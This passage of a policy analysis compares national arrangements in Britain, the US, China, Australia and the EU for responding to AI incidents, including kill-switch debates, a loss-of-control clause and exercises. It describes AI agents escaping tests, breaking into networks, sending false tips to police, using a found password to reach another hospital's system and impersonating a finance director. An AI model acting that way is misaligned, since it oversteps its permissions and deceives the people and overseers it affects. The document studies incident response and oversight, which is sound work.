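But Sobel's definition of an emergency comes from cyber law, and it would have excluded some of the worst AI incidents. A model that taught people to grow a pathogen could create a catastrophic risk without compromising any network. The definition also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. OpenAI's experimental model was available to neither in July, so a similar escape from a British test would not have qualified, however serious it became. And because the amendment takes its definition of a data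 centre from British regulations, it would presumably not have applied to a model running in Virginia.

Amendment 6, a more modest proposal, would have brought in AI expertise. Under the regulations, essential services report incidents to the national response team, which is part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). If the team thought machine learning was materially involved in an incident, it would have had 72 hours to send the technical information to the AI Security Institute. This was a simple way to get evidence to people who understand how models behave, while cyber responders would still receive the first report. It would have worked only for incidents that somebody already had to report under cyber law.

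The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June and moved to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By early September, peers were also calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the objection that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. The events of June support this objection, because a power to switch models off would not have helped British users when they lost Fable because of an American order. In the same month, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on its dependence on foreign technology.

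On 11 September, the UK government rejected the peers' call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*.

No British minister can recall an open-weight model or switch off a server abroad. That is a weak argument against Sobel's amendment, though, because it would have let ministers shut down particular systems and did not depend on being able to stop all of them. A better objection is that a data centre usually serves many customers. Shutting one down to stop a misbehaving agent might also cut off a hospital's records and a bank's payments, and a false alarm could do more harm than the agent.

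The two sides may be closer than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Part 4 of the Bill already lets ministers give directions in the interests of national security. They could perhaps use this power to order an AI system to be disconnected, at least if a regulated organisation was running it. Sobel's amendment would have added an explicit power to order disconnection, the equipment to carry it out and some practice in doing so.

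### Plans for agents that cause serious harm

A month after the government refused the shutdown power, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised a "specialist capability" for major incidents involving AI agents. He told Parliament on 12 October that officials would need to find the cause fast, limit the danger and help anyone who had been harmed (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

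Supporting the people affected goes further than most cyber arrangements, which largely leave a private victim to handle its own affairs. Parnes also finds this support lacking in the American practices for agent incidents. The Philadelphia police could have used such help in July, even if it only meant being told that their tip had come from a machine.

So far, however, the capability consists of plans that the Cabinet Office is developing with the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Narayan called these "the first steps" and did not say which of the four bodies would lead a response, how many people would be on call or when they would be ready. Cabinet Office officials acknowledge that the work will require new expertise.

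The choice of bodies is sensible, because the NCSC knows how to run an incident at the weekend and the institute's staff can interpret what an agent did. But they need a leader. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for the Bill when it was introduced, but the government has recently closed it and divided its functions among other departments. NCC Group, a security company, reports that this has raised concerns in Parliament about accountability and clarity.

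The plans cover cases in which "AI agents cause serious harm". That would include another incident like the one at Hugging Face if the damage were bad enough. It would probably not include an agent that escapes without harming anyone, or a chatbot that feeds its users' delusions, because the chatbot takes no actions of its own.

Narayan's other measures were mostly about preventing incidents. In two pilot schemes, government staff used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments, and the government is now extending the programme. This is ordinary cyber defence with a better tool, and it should help against both human hackers and AI agents that go astray.

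The AI Security Institute is also testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If one of them later causes an incident, the institute's staff will already know something about how it behaves. But ministers had spent the preceding weeks negotiating with the developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. Britain's best source of expertise on AI incidents therefore depends partly on decisions made abroad.

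### The clause on losing control of an agent

In the same statement, Narayan said the government was considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control, including how organisations might identify and report near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to the new clause on 26 October.

The clause extends cyber law to the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The 2018 regulations are about protecting computer systems, but an operator can lose control of an agent even when nobody has attacked it and every system is working.

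The clause gives little detail about what companies will have to do. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it will help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, but consultation with industry and secondary legislation will follow. Ministers write secondary legislation under powers granted by an Act, and Parliament can normally accept or reject it but not amend it.

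The clause may also apply well beyond Britain. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems. A wide reach makes sense because rules that applied only to British hospitals and utilities would miss the American developers that hold most of the evidence. But an inspection in San Francisco would be harder to enforce, and the government would probably have to rely on a company's wish to keep selling in Britain.

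Smith's concern about discretion is harder to answer, because the regulations will settle the questions that matter most to companies, and much is still undecided. In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Leeds uses an AI agent to order supplies. One night the hospital runs short of surgical gloves. The agent finds a password in an old email and logs in to another hospital's stock system to reserve some, and nobody's treatment suffers.

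The second hospital might have nothing serious enough to report under ordinary cyber rules. A rule about loss of control could require a report from the first hospital, from the developer of the agent's model, or from both. If both have to report, someone has to match the two reports. If only the hospital has to, the authorities may never learn that the same model has done this in 30 other places.

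Suppose the agent had no password and instead wrote to 40 suppliers, pretending to be the hospital's finance director. The hospital has lost control of its agent just as badly, but there is no break-in. Regulations that apply only to AI "cyber security incidents", the term Telecompaper uses, could easily leave this case out. Regulations that cover every loss of control would include it, but they would also include many trivial mistakes unless ministers set a threshold for severity.

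The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. MPs voted by 260 to 98 to reject Amendment 108, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Labour MPs cast 258 of the 260 votes to reject it, so the government evidently opposed it. Amendment 108 is therefore unlikely to have been the AI clause, which was the government's own. When the Commons rejects a Lords amendment, the Bill goes back to the Lords and cannot become law until both Houses agree on the text. Even then, the duties that matter for AI agents would have to wait for the regulations.

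The argument over a power to shut down AI systems has continued outside the Bill. *Guardrails for growth*, a November report from the Commons business committee, covers both that power and incident reporting.

### AI in American cyber guidance

American agencies were practising for AI incidents well before any agent had escaped from a test. In June 2024, CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on the subject. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours talking through how they would respond to an invented cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA held another exercise that September.

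In January 2025 CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook sets out what companies should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and what CISA will do with the information. Sharing is voluntary. The playbook defines an incident by the familiar security properties, applied to the AI system and anything connected with it. It would therefore be useful to a company whose model had been stolen, but not to one whose model had written to the police.

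The Trump administration kept to this approach. An executive order in June 2025 told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to manage weaknesses in AI software within their existing processes. The next month the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for AI to become part of existing doctrine on incident response. The plan has three main instructions on the subject:

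- NIST should work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, practices and equipment of response teams.
- CISA should revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow in a cyber incident. An agency's head of information security would have to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI security.

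The second instruction is good because it brings in people who understand AI while leaving the incident with those who know how to run a response. But it applies only to federal agencies, so a private hospital or an AI developer can choose whom to consult.

The plan also assumes that existing doctrine is the right place for AI incidents. NIST's work in May 2026 suggests this is only partly true. NIST is updating SP 800-61 to cover attacks on AI systems, but it is exploring separate resources for developers whose own models cause harm.

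The first workstream builds on a guide that responders have used for years and a legal definition that federal agencies already apply, whereas the second began with working categories that NIST had to revise within six months, after the summer's escapes. The second workstream's clearest result so far is October's ten practices for agent incidents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) notes that these practices are voluntary.

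CISA has continued to work mainly on attacks. At the start of December it issued new guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing more AI-driven attacks (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Faster containment is the right priority when a model can break through a company network in an afternoon. It protects the organisation under attack but does not settle who deals with the agent's owner.

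### A task force without CISA

President Trump announced a White House task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. CISA was not among its members.

PPD-41, the directive on cyber incidents, gives the Director of National Intelligence only a supporting role. A task force that advises the president on policy may not need CISA. But if it coordinated the response to an incident, it would lack CISA's experience, the most of any agency, in helping companies that have just lost their networks.

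Bringing CISA in would not solve everything, because it would still lack the clear power over other agencies that the CSIS commentary found missing.

Suppose that several hundred agents escape from a developer's test and start breaking into water companies. The cyber part of the response is clear enough. The FBI investigates, CISA helps the water companies, and the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. But the quickest way to end the attack is to stop the agents at their source, and the group coordinates agencies but can't command them or anyone else. If the developer doubts that the agents are its own, or wants to finish checking before it shuts down a profitable model, no one in the group clearly has the power to overrule it.

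The government can act against a developer, as its June order to Anthropic showed. But that order covered who could use two models and did not create a procedure for stopping an agent.

Federal officials might also be slow to learn that the agents had escaped. Developers must report such events under state law, so a state office would have to pass the report to Washington before anyone there could connect it with the water companies.

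### Incidents without a clear lead

The table shows how each country's arrangements, as of early December 2026, would apply to the kinds of cases discussed so far. "No clear lead" means that no body is responsible for running the response, although several may have relevant powers.

| Incident | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to break into a hospital | The NCSC helps the hospital, and the police investigate | CISA helps the hospital, and the FBI investigates |
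| A thief steals a developer's model | The NCSC and the police | CISA and the FBI |
| A company's own agent breaks into another company | The NCSC can help the victim. Four bodies are planning how to deal with the agent, with no lead named | CISA and the FBI can help the victim. No clear lead for stopping or correcting the agent |
| An agent sends false messages to a public body | No clear lead | No clear lead |
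| One faulty model gives bad answers in a bank, a pharmacy and a school | Separate regulators, with no clear lead for the shared fault | Separate regulators, with no clear lead for the shared fault |
| A model helps someone to grow a pathogen | Police and health authorities, once they know about it | The FBI and health authorities, once they know about it |
| A chatbot worsens the mental health of many users | No clear lead | No clear lead, though states can sue the developer |

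Britain is closer to filling the gap for agents. It has named the bodies that should plan the response, and the new clause gives ministers a way to demand information from developers. If the regulations are broad enough, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute could learn of an escape in time to contain it. Britain's remaining gaps mostly concern harms in which no agent acts and no system fails, such as those caused by the faulty model and the chatbot.

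The American gap is wider because it includes AI agents. NIST writes guidance but does not manage emergencies. CAISI can test a model but cannot give orders to its developer. The FBI needs to suspect a crime, which may be hard when no person intended the break-in. The task force has the president's attention, but its leader normally works in intelligence.

Both countries could still miss small incidents even if all these plans succeed. A police force in Leeds or Philadelphia that received another false tip from an AI model tomorrow would still have to wait for the developer to notice and get in touch.

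## What have China, Australia and the European Union decided?

China has gone furthest in setting up national arrangements for AI emergencies, though it relies mainly on its cyber authorities. Australia has promised to handle AI incidents within a framework that assigns a lead to each kind of emergency, but AI incidents do not clearly fit any of the kinds it lists. In the European Union, companies report AI incidents and cyber incidents to different bodies, and there are few links between the two reporting systems. If an AI system did serious harm while every computer was working normally, officials in all three places would have to improvise to some extent.

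### AI in China's emergency plan

In February 2025, China's leaders issued a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace arrangements from 2005. It is an all-hazards framework, a single system that covers every kind of emergency and names a lead body for each. The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order. Cyber, data and information security incidents count as accidents, along with oil spills and nuclear accidents.

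The plan, published by Xinhua as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mentions AI security only once, in a long list of things for officials to monitor that also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. AI is not on the list of emergency types, and no body leads on it. The central cyberspace office, better known abroad as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), leads on cyber, data and information security.

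China's plan only tells officials to watch for AI trouble, but some accounts credit it with more. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors write in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that only China has a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

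Still, officials could use the plan's general procedures if an AI incident were sudden and serious enough, and some of those procedures would suit it well. Officials must immediately report anything that could grow into a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the thresholds. That would cover the theft of model weights, which California's SB 53 makes reportable only after somebody has died or been injured. Everyone who enters the scene of an emergency must obey a single command, whereas the American coordination group cannot give orders to anyone. Afterwards, local authorities should offer counselling and legal help to the people affected, which cyber arrangements rarely include.

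Other parts of the plan fit AI badly. Provinces take charge of the two most serious levels of emergency in their area, and cities and counties take charge of the rest. Dividing responsibility by area suits a flood, which has a location, better than a chatbot that misleads people in every province. The plan passes emergencies that cross regional boundaries up to a common superior, here the central government. National leaders can also create a new command body, but they would have to do it in the middle of the emergency. The plan covers only sudden events, so it would probably not cover a slow decline in the mental health of a chatbot's users.

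### A guideline built on cyber standards

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has produced more detailed guidance for companies that provide generative AI services. It opened a draft for two weeks of public comment in December 2024 and adopted the final version on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency response*.

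TC260 borrowed heavily from existing cyber standards. It took the incident types from a standard published in 2023 and the detailed preparation measures from another published in 2017, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The ten types include content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

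The guideline has four severity levels: particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. Providers choose a level based on how important the affected service and data are, how much business they have lost and how much harm society has suffered. The scale closely resembles the one that China's Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) sets for most kinds of emergency.

The response has four phases, which Werner (2024), in *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, describes from the draft:

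1. In preparation, the provider writes its procedures and arranges outside help.
2. In monitoring and early warning, it watches for abnormal activity or content in real time.
3. In emergency handling, it rates the incident and responds accordingly, for example by adjusting or suspending the service.
4. In review and improvement, it audits what happened and runs simulations.

The Emergency Response Law also has four phases, but its last one is recovery and reconstruction. TC260 replaced this phase with a review, which helps the provider, and dropped the part that helps people who have been harmed.

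China's draft covers incidents in which every system is intact, because the cyber standard it borrows from treats harmful content as a type of security incident. Borrowing from cyber standards would normally exclude such incidents. One of the draft's examples is an AI system that gave out misleading medical information. If a chatbot persuaded a patient to stop taking insulin, the case would have a severity level and a response procedure in China, but would hardly count as an incident under the EU's cyber rules.

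This wide scope is partly political. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guideline as a way of controlling content, although the guideline also covers other risks. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis that ranks information control first among the Chinese government's concerns about AI. A provider with limited staff might well watch more closely for banned opinions than for bad medical advice.

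The guideline is less useful for agents. When the wholesaler's purchasing agent paid a stranger €40,000, it produced no harmful content, leaked no data and attacked nobody. TC260 wrote the guideline for providers of AI services, so it might not cover an agent that escaped from a developer's private test.

China's cyber rules have much shorter deadlines than Europe's. Since November 2025, organisations have had four hours, and sometimes one hour in finance, to make an initial report on any cyber incident in the top three severity levels, according to the law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026). A leak of personal data reaches the lowest of those levels if it affects more than a million people and the highest if it affects more than 100 million. These thresholds would work for a leak from an AI service, but they cannot measure the harm done by a chatbot's advice.

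### China's cyber authorities and AI agents

Chinese regulators had an early test with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies over data security concerns. CNCERT, the national cyber response team, warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data.

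That kind of failure involves no attacker, so CNCERT was already looking beyond ordinary cyberattacks. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down if they misbehaved. But warning people about a risky product is easier than managing an emergency, and the episode did not show who would take charge if an agent did serious damage across several sectors.

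Since then, China has continued to build its AI arrangements on its cyber institutions. The Cybersecurity Law has covered AI since revisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight*. In May, CNCERT announced a programme to test the cybersecurity of AI, with guidance from the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*.

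In July, China's standards authority began work on mandatory security requirements for AI agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a bulletin from a national research centre for industrial control security. The government also promised to speed up work on an AI law. The requirements or the law could name a lead for AI incidents, but neither has to do so.

### Proposals for catastrophic risk in China

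Zhang and colleagues deal with much rarer events, in which AI causes damage on the scale of a major natural disaster. Their two main examples are an AI model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction and one that escapes human control, copies itself and gathers resources. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*.

The paper's main proposal is to require frontier safety policies, which several leading AI companies already have. In such a policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might commit to tighter security and restricted access for any model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The table shows how the paper's proposals fit the four phases of the Emergency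 Response Law, with the closest cyber practice in the last column.

| Phase | Proposals for AI | Closest cyber practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Tie safeguards to dangerous abilities, share information about threats, set up channels between developers and government | Access controls and threat sharing |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests, have computing providers look for AI systems that are copying themselves | Monitoring logs and network traffic |
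| Response and rescue | Fix the fault, restrict the model inside and outside the company, report to the authorities | Isolating machines and notifying authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame, update safety policies, rehearse past incidents and near misses | Post-incident reviews and drills |

Frontier safety policies mostly serve the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues liken their focus to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes, and acknowledge that response and recovery need other measures. This focus is reasonable for disasters that nobody could reverse. But the proposals do not specify who would command a response, and their recovery phase covers learning lessons but includes nothing for the people harmed.

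China already has a way to enforce such policies. Many providers of public AI services must register with regulators and pass a safety assessment before release, and a national standard lists 31 risks to check. Zhang and colleagues would add tests for catastrophic abilities and refuse registration to companies without a frontier safety policy. These rules would be much stronger than promises. Three Chinese companies signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but none has published the safety framework it promised. Five of the other 17 signatories have not either.

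Registration happens just before release, so an unreleased model, like the experimental one in OpenAI's July test, could escape from a Chinese laboratory before anyone applied to register it.

### Australia's lead for each hazard

Australia's all-hazards system, the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, specifies who leads, who coordinates and which national plan applies for each hazard it lists. In a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister leads, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates and officials follow the Australian Cyber Response Plan. The framework defines cyber incidents by the usual security properties. The National Coordination Mechanism brings together the organisations needed in a crisis.

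In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government promised to prepare for "any potential AI-related incident" within this framework. It said it was evaluating how potential AI harms fitted the existing arrangements, but it did not add AI to the list of hazards.

Until the government settles that question, an AI incident would probably go to whoever leads on the hazard it most resembles. This would work reasonably well when AI causes a familiar kind of emergency. If AI agents broke into a water company, the cybersecurity minister would lead, as if people had done it.

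It would work less well if the hazard and its source needed different experts. Suppose several Australian states use an American company's AI model to answer calls during bushfires, and after an update it starts directing some callers towards the fire. The officials who lead on bushfires can warn residents and send police to the affected roads. They also need the developer to withdraw the update, but they may not know whom to call or whether the developer's staff are awake. The cyber plan does not clearly apply either, because nobody has attacked the model.

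Officials could use the coordination mechanism to bring everyone together, but they would need to know whom to invite. Grundy and Sadler point out that most AI developers, data-centre operators and AI safety experts are unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system. The government has built its contacts with infrastructure owners through a critical infrastructure law and an information-sharing network, but the law does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk. Grundy and Sadler want a dedicated AI crisis plan to fill these gaps, although the government could make many of the contacts without one.

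### Two reporting systems in Europe

In the European Union, reports of cyber incidents under NIS2 go to national response teams or authorities, while reports of serious AI incidents under the AI Act go to national market authorities or the European Commission's AI Office. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission published draft guidance on these AI reports, with a standard template, in September 2025.

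A single event can require both reports. Suppose a developer in Paris discovers that someone has stolen a copy of its most capable model. If NIS2 covers the developer, it has to warn the French authorities within 24 hours. If it has signed the Commission's Code of Practice, it also has five days to tell the AI Office. The French authorities can start looking for the thief at once, but they may not know what harm the thief could do with the model. The AI Office is better placed to judge that, and it could hear about the theft four days after they do.

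Somebody in the Commission could connect the two reports. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which takes part in EU-CyCLONe, the network of national authorities that manages large cyber incidents. But the Council of the European Union's Cyber Blueprint does not list the AI Office, or any other AI authority, among the main networks and actors. The connection would therefore depend on colleagues talking to each other, which is unreliable if an emergency happens at the weekend.

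In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single reporting website, run by ENISA, where companies would file one report to satisfy NIS2, the privacy rules and the rules for financial firms, among others. The proposal did not cover serious incidents under the AI Act. Adding them would be fairly simple and would save the Paris developer some paperwork, but officials would still need to decide who acts on a report that involves no compromised system.

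The Commission has also approached AI mainly as a cybersecurity issue. In July 2026 it presented a plan to deal with AI that finds software weaknesses, automates attacks and makes incidents faster and larger (*New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI*, 2026). The factsheet for its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the broader aim of understanding advanced models and their risks before they reach the market, which could give officials useful knowledge before an incident.

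If an AI incident without a cyberattack became a European crisis, national ministers could still respond together through the EU's general crisis procedure, the Integrated Political Crisis Response. Below the ministers, the EU has weaker arrangements for AI incidents than for cyber incidents. In a cyber incident, the response teams investigate the cause and EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences. If a faulty model harmed people in ten countries, the market authorities and the AI Office would have to do both jobs, although the EU set them up to regulate products.

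The Council warned in the Blueprint against creating new structures for particular sectors that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work. The warning is sensible, but a network for AI incidents in which no system was compromised would duplicate very little of that work.

### Incidents that cross borders

National arrangements may be too narrow for an AI incident, because the developer, the computers and the people harmed can easily be in different countries. The most dangerous cases could involve the United States and China. Axios reported that, after a summit with China in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

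Such a channel is most clearly useful when an incident looks like an attack. Suppose agents escape from a test at an American company and break into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's defenders would see a skilled intruder working from American servers, and Chinese officials might reasonably suspect American intelligence. A quick message explaining that the agents belonged to a company, which was shutting them down, could prevent retaliation.

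Washington can send that message only if it knows about the escape, and OpenAI took nine days in July to discover what its agents had done. Reporting through a state office could add further delay. Beijing would also have to believe the message, even though a government caught spying might well blame a runaway AI agent. The company's logs would help, especially if experts trusted by both sides could examine them.

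Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argues that governments should agree on such arrangements before a crisis. It compares emergency channels between leaders to the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also suggests agreeing on "red lines" that would activate prepared procedures when crossed. For instance, evidence that AI was helping to design a biological weapon could trigger an immediate exchange of threat reports.

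Governments could also draft whole agreements in advance and sign them when political conditions change. American negotiators did something like this with a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The draft was ready years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House recommends settling an AI agreement's main obligations first and keeping its parts modular enough to suit different crises.

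The institute's historical evidence supports preparing early. In 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed its own arrangements afterwards, but the attack produced little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready, according to Chatham House. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments could act through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which already existed. These are only two cases, and banks and computer worms differ from AI agents in many ways. But the case for preparing early does not depend on close similarity, because officials have little time to negotiate in any emergency.

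COVID-19 is a more worrying precedent. Chatham House found that crises are less likely to lead to good governance when people dispute their origin or can blame a particular country. The Chinese port case could easily have both problems.

Within countries, the institute recommends emergency powers that start automatically when an incident meets conditions set in advance. Governments could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems, subject to court review. This would address one weakness of the British and American arrangements, in which nobody clearly has the job of stopping a developer's agent. Automatic powers risk false alarms, so officials would need to be able to check the conditions quickly. One such condition could be that an agent continues to break into networks after its operator has tried to stop it.

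Chatham House also wants teams of technical experts who can respond across borders, as medical experts do during epidemics. It suggests basing them in the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together. The institutes have the right skills, but they would need more staff on call and clear authority to enter a company during an incident.

The institute considers teams from allied countries the most practical way to start, since allies already share intelligence. Such a team could help if a faulty American model harmed people in Australia and Europe. It would be much less useful at the Chinese port, where officials would have little reason to believe America's allies.

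## Should AI incidents be handled inside cyber arrangements?

If allied experts came to help with a faulty AI model, they would need someone in the host country to report to. In most countries the obvious candidate is the national cyber agency, which already has staff responding to computer incidents around the clock. Some planners would build on that capacity, while others think AI emergencies need their own place in national planning. The two sides are closer than they sound, because all the main proposals would include cyber responders and change today's plans.

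### Building on what cyber agencies have

A cyber agency has staff on watch, legal powers over at least some companies, and contacts it has tested in exercises and real attacks. A new AI emergency body would need years to acquire these. Cyber agencies have also started to work on AI agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026) released guidance on adopting agents carefully, together with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These agencies could already call each other about an AI emergency. But advising on how to adopt agents is very different from stopping one, and their contacts are mostly other cyber specialists.

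In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), who chairs the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises large companies to add an AI procedure to their existing incident plan, with the same leaders and the same way of choosing a crisis commander. Hengesbaugh argues that a standalone plan would add work and confusion, and that AI incidents often overlap with cyber, privacy and intellectual property incidents. A new process would also waste the "muscle memory" of staff who have been through a few ransomware attacks.

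This is sound advice for a company, and it covers incidents with no attacker, such as a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants. It applies less well to governments. A chief executive can put the lawyers, the engineers and the personnel department under one commander, but a cyber agency usually can't give orders to the police or the health ministry, which have their own laws and ministers.

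The best reason to start with cyber responders is that nobody may know the cause in the first few hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants, who included current and former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. The players learned only a week later in the exercise's timeline that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

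The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They wanted to act against further Chinese moves around Taiwan if China had attacked, but needed China's help at once to lock down networks if AI agents had done it. They could hardly do both, so they also looked for steps that would be right whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Cyber responders could lead on the first two. However, RAND designed the incident to look like a cyberattack, so the exercise can't show how often real AI incidents look like one.

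Sending an AI incident to cyber responders first doesn't guarantee that the response will start quickly, either. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a scenario in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had these problems even though cyber arrangements ought to cope best with this kind of AI incident.

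A second emergency organisation could make such delays worse. If an AI agent is moving through a company's network, cyber investigators may want to leave one affected machine running to see where else the agent has been, while AI specialists want every copy of it stopped. With two chains of command, the company would get conflicting instructions. This objection applies to two organisations with equal authority, but not to a system in which a central crisis unit names one leader for each incident, even if that leader is not the cyber agency.

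Small countries have another reason to share cyber arrangements. Staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A country with 20 people who understand AI models can't spare five of them to wait for one serious call a year. It could have its cyber agency answer calls and keep one AI specialist on call at home. That would solve the staffing problem, but the country would still have to decide who should lead.

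Practice also matters. Jackson (2026) suggests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, with many falling well short of a national catastrophe. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If that is right, whoever handles the small incidents every week will be best prepared for a large one. That is now usually a cyber team, but if AI incidents became common enough, a dedicated AI team would get plenty of practice too.

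Chatham House found that governments and institutions in past crises used existing mechanisms more often than they created new ones, which gives some support for handling AI incidents through existing arrangements. But these need not be cyber arrangements. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, could extend its existing crisis coordination arrangements to financial shocks involving AI.

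### The case for planning separately

Calls for AI emergency planning began well before the escapes of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would cope with three imagined threats. In one, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it. In another, a foreign power steals a model's weights. In the third, users bypass the safeguards on a publicly released model and develop biological weapons.

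Wasil and colleagues found gaps in detecting such threats, warning senior officials and responding. The gap in warning senior officials is the most relevant here. A junior official might hear something alarming about a model and not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who lacks the background to see the danger. A cyber agency could easily have the same trouble with a warning that doesn't involve hacking.

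Wasil and colleagues recommend a preparedness office for AI, modelled partly on the White House's pandemic office, along with regular drills and written plans that include triggers and contact details. But they would accept AI specialists on existing hotlines, including those of CISA and the FBI, and they want the government to add AI to the National Preparedness System, the American framework for all kinds of emergencies. Planning specifically for AI therefore doesn't require a separate organisation.

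Grundy and Sadler reached a similar position on Australia, where AI incidents could go to the cybersecurity minister by default. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) argues that treating AI incidents as cyber incidents creates uncertainty about who leads, brings in the wrong people, makes the problem harder to understand and provides the wrong playbook. They give two examples where they say the harm does not come from a breach: a model that coaches people through making biological weapons, and one that evades its operator and copies itself.

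The weapons example is convincing. The example of a model copying itself is less so, because the model has to put the copies somewhere. If it uses other people's computers without permission, it has compromised them, and cyber responders will have a lot of work to do.

The complaint about leadership doesn't apply at the start of an incident, because sending the incident to the cybersecurity minister immediately gives it a leader, which many AI incidents would otherwise lack. Leadership becomes uncertain some hours later, if responders find no breach and the minister has no obvious reason to stay in charge.

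Grundy and Sadler are right that the usual cyber contacts include too few AI developers and safety experts, but a government could fix that fairly cheaply by keeping a list and inviting them to exercises. The playbook responses they want officials to prepare include isolating systems and rolling back a service, which cyber responders already know how to do. Even Gruetzemacher, who considers loss of control a policy area of its own, proposes steps that closely follow the 2012 version of NIST's response cycle.

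Cyber playbooks are weaker on the other responses described in The Strategist, such as restricting access to a model or changing its settings. Officials would need to know who can authorise such a step and which hospitals or banks would lose a service they rely on. They are unlikely to work that out well in the middle of an emergency.

Grundy and Sadler's own definition is too broad, whereas the cyber one is too narrow. In The Strategist, they count any danger to the public or to national security as an AI crisis if a frontier AI system "is involved". As more hackers use advanced models, their definition could come to include most serious cyberattacks and take them away from the people who handle them best.

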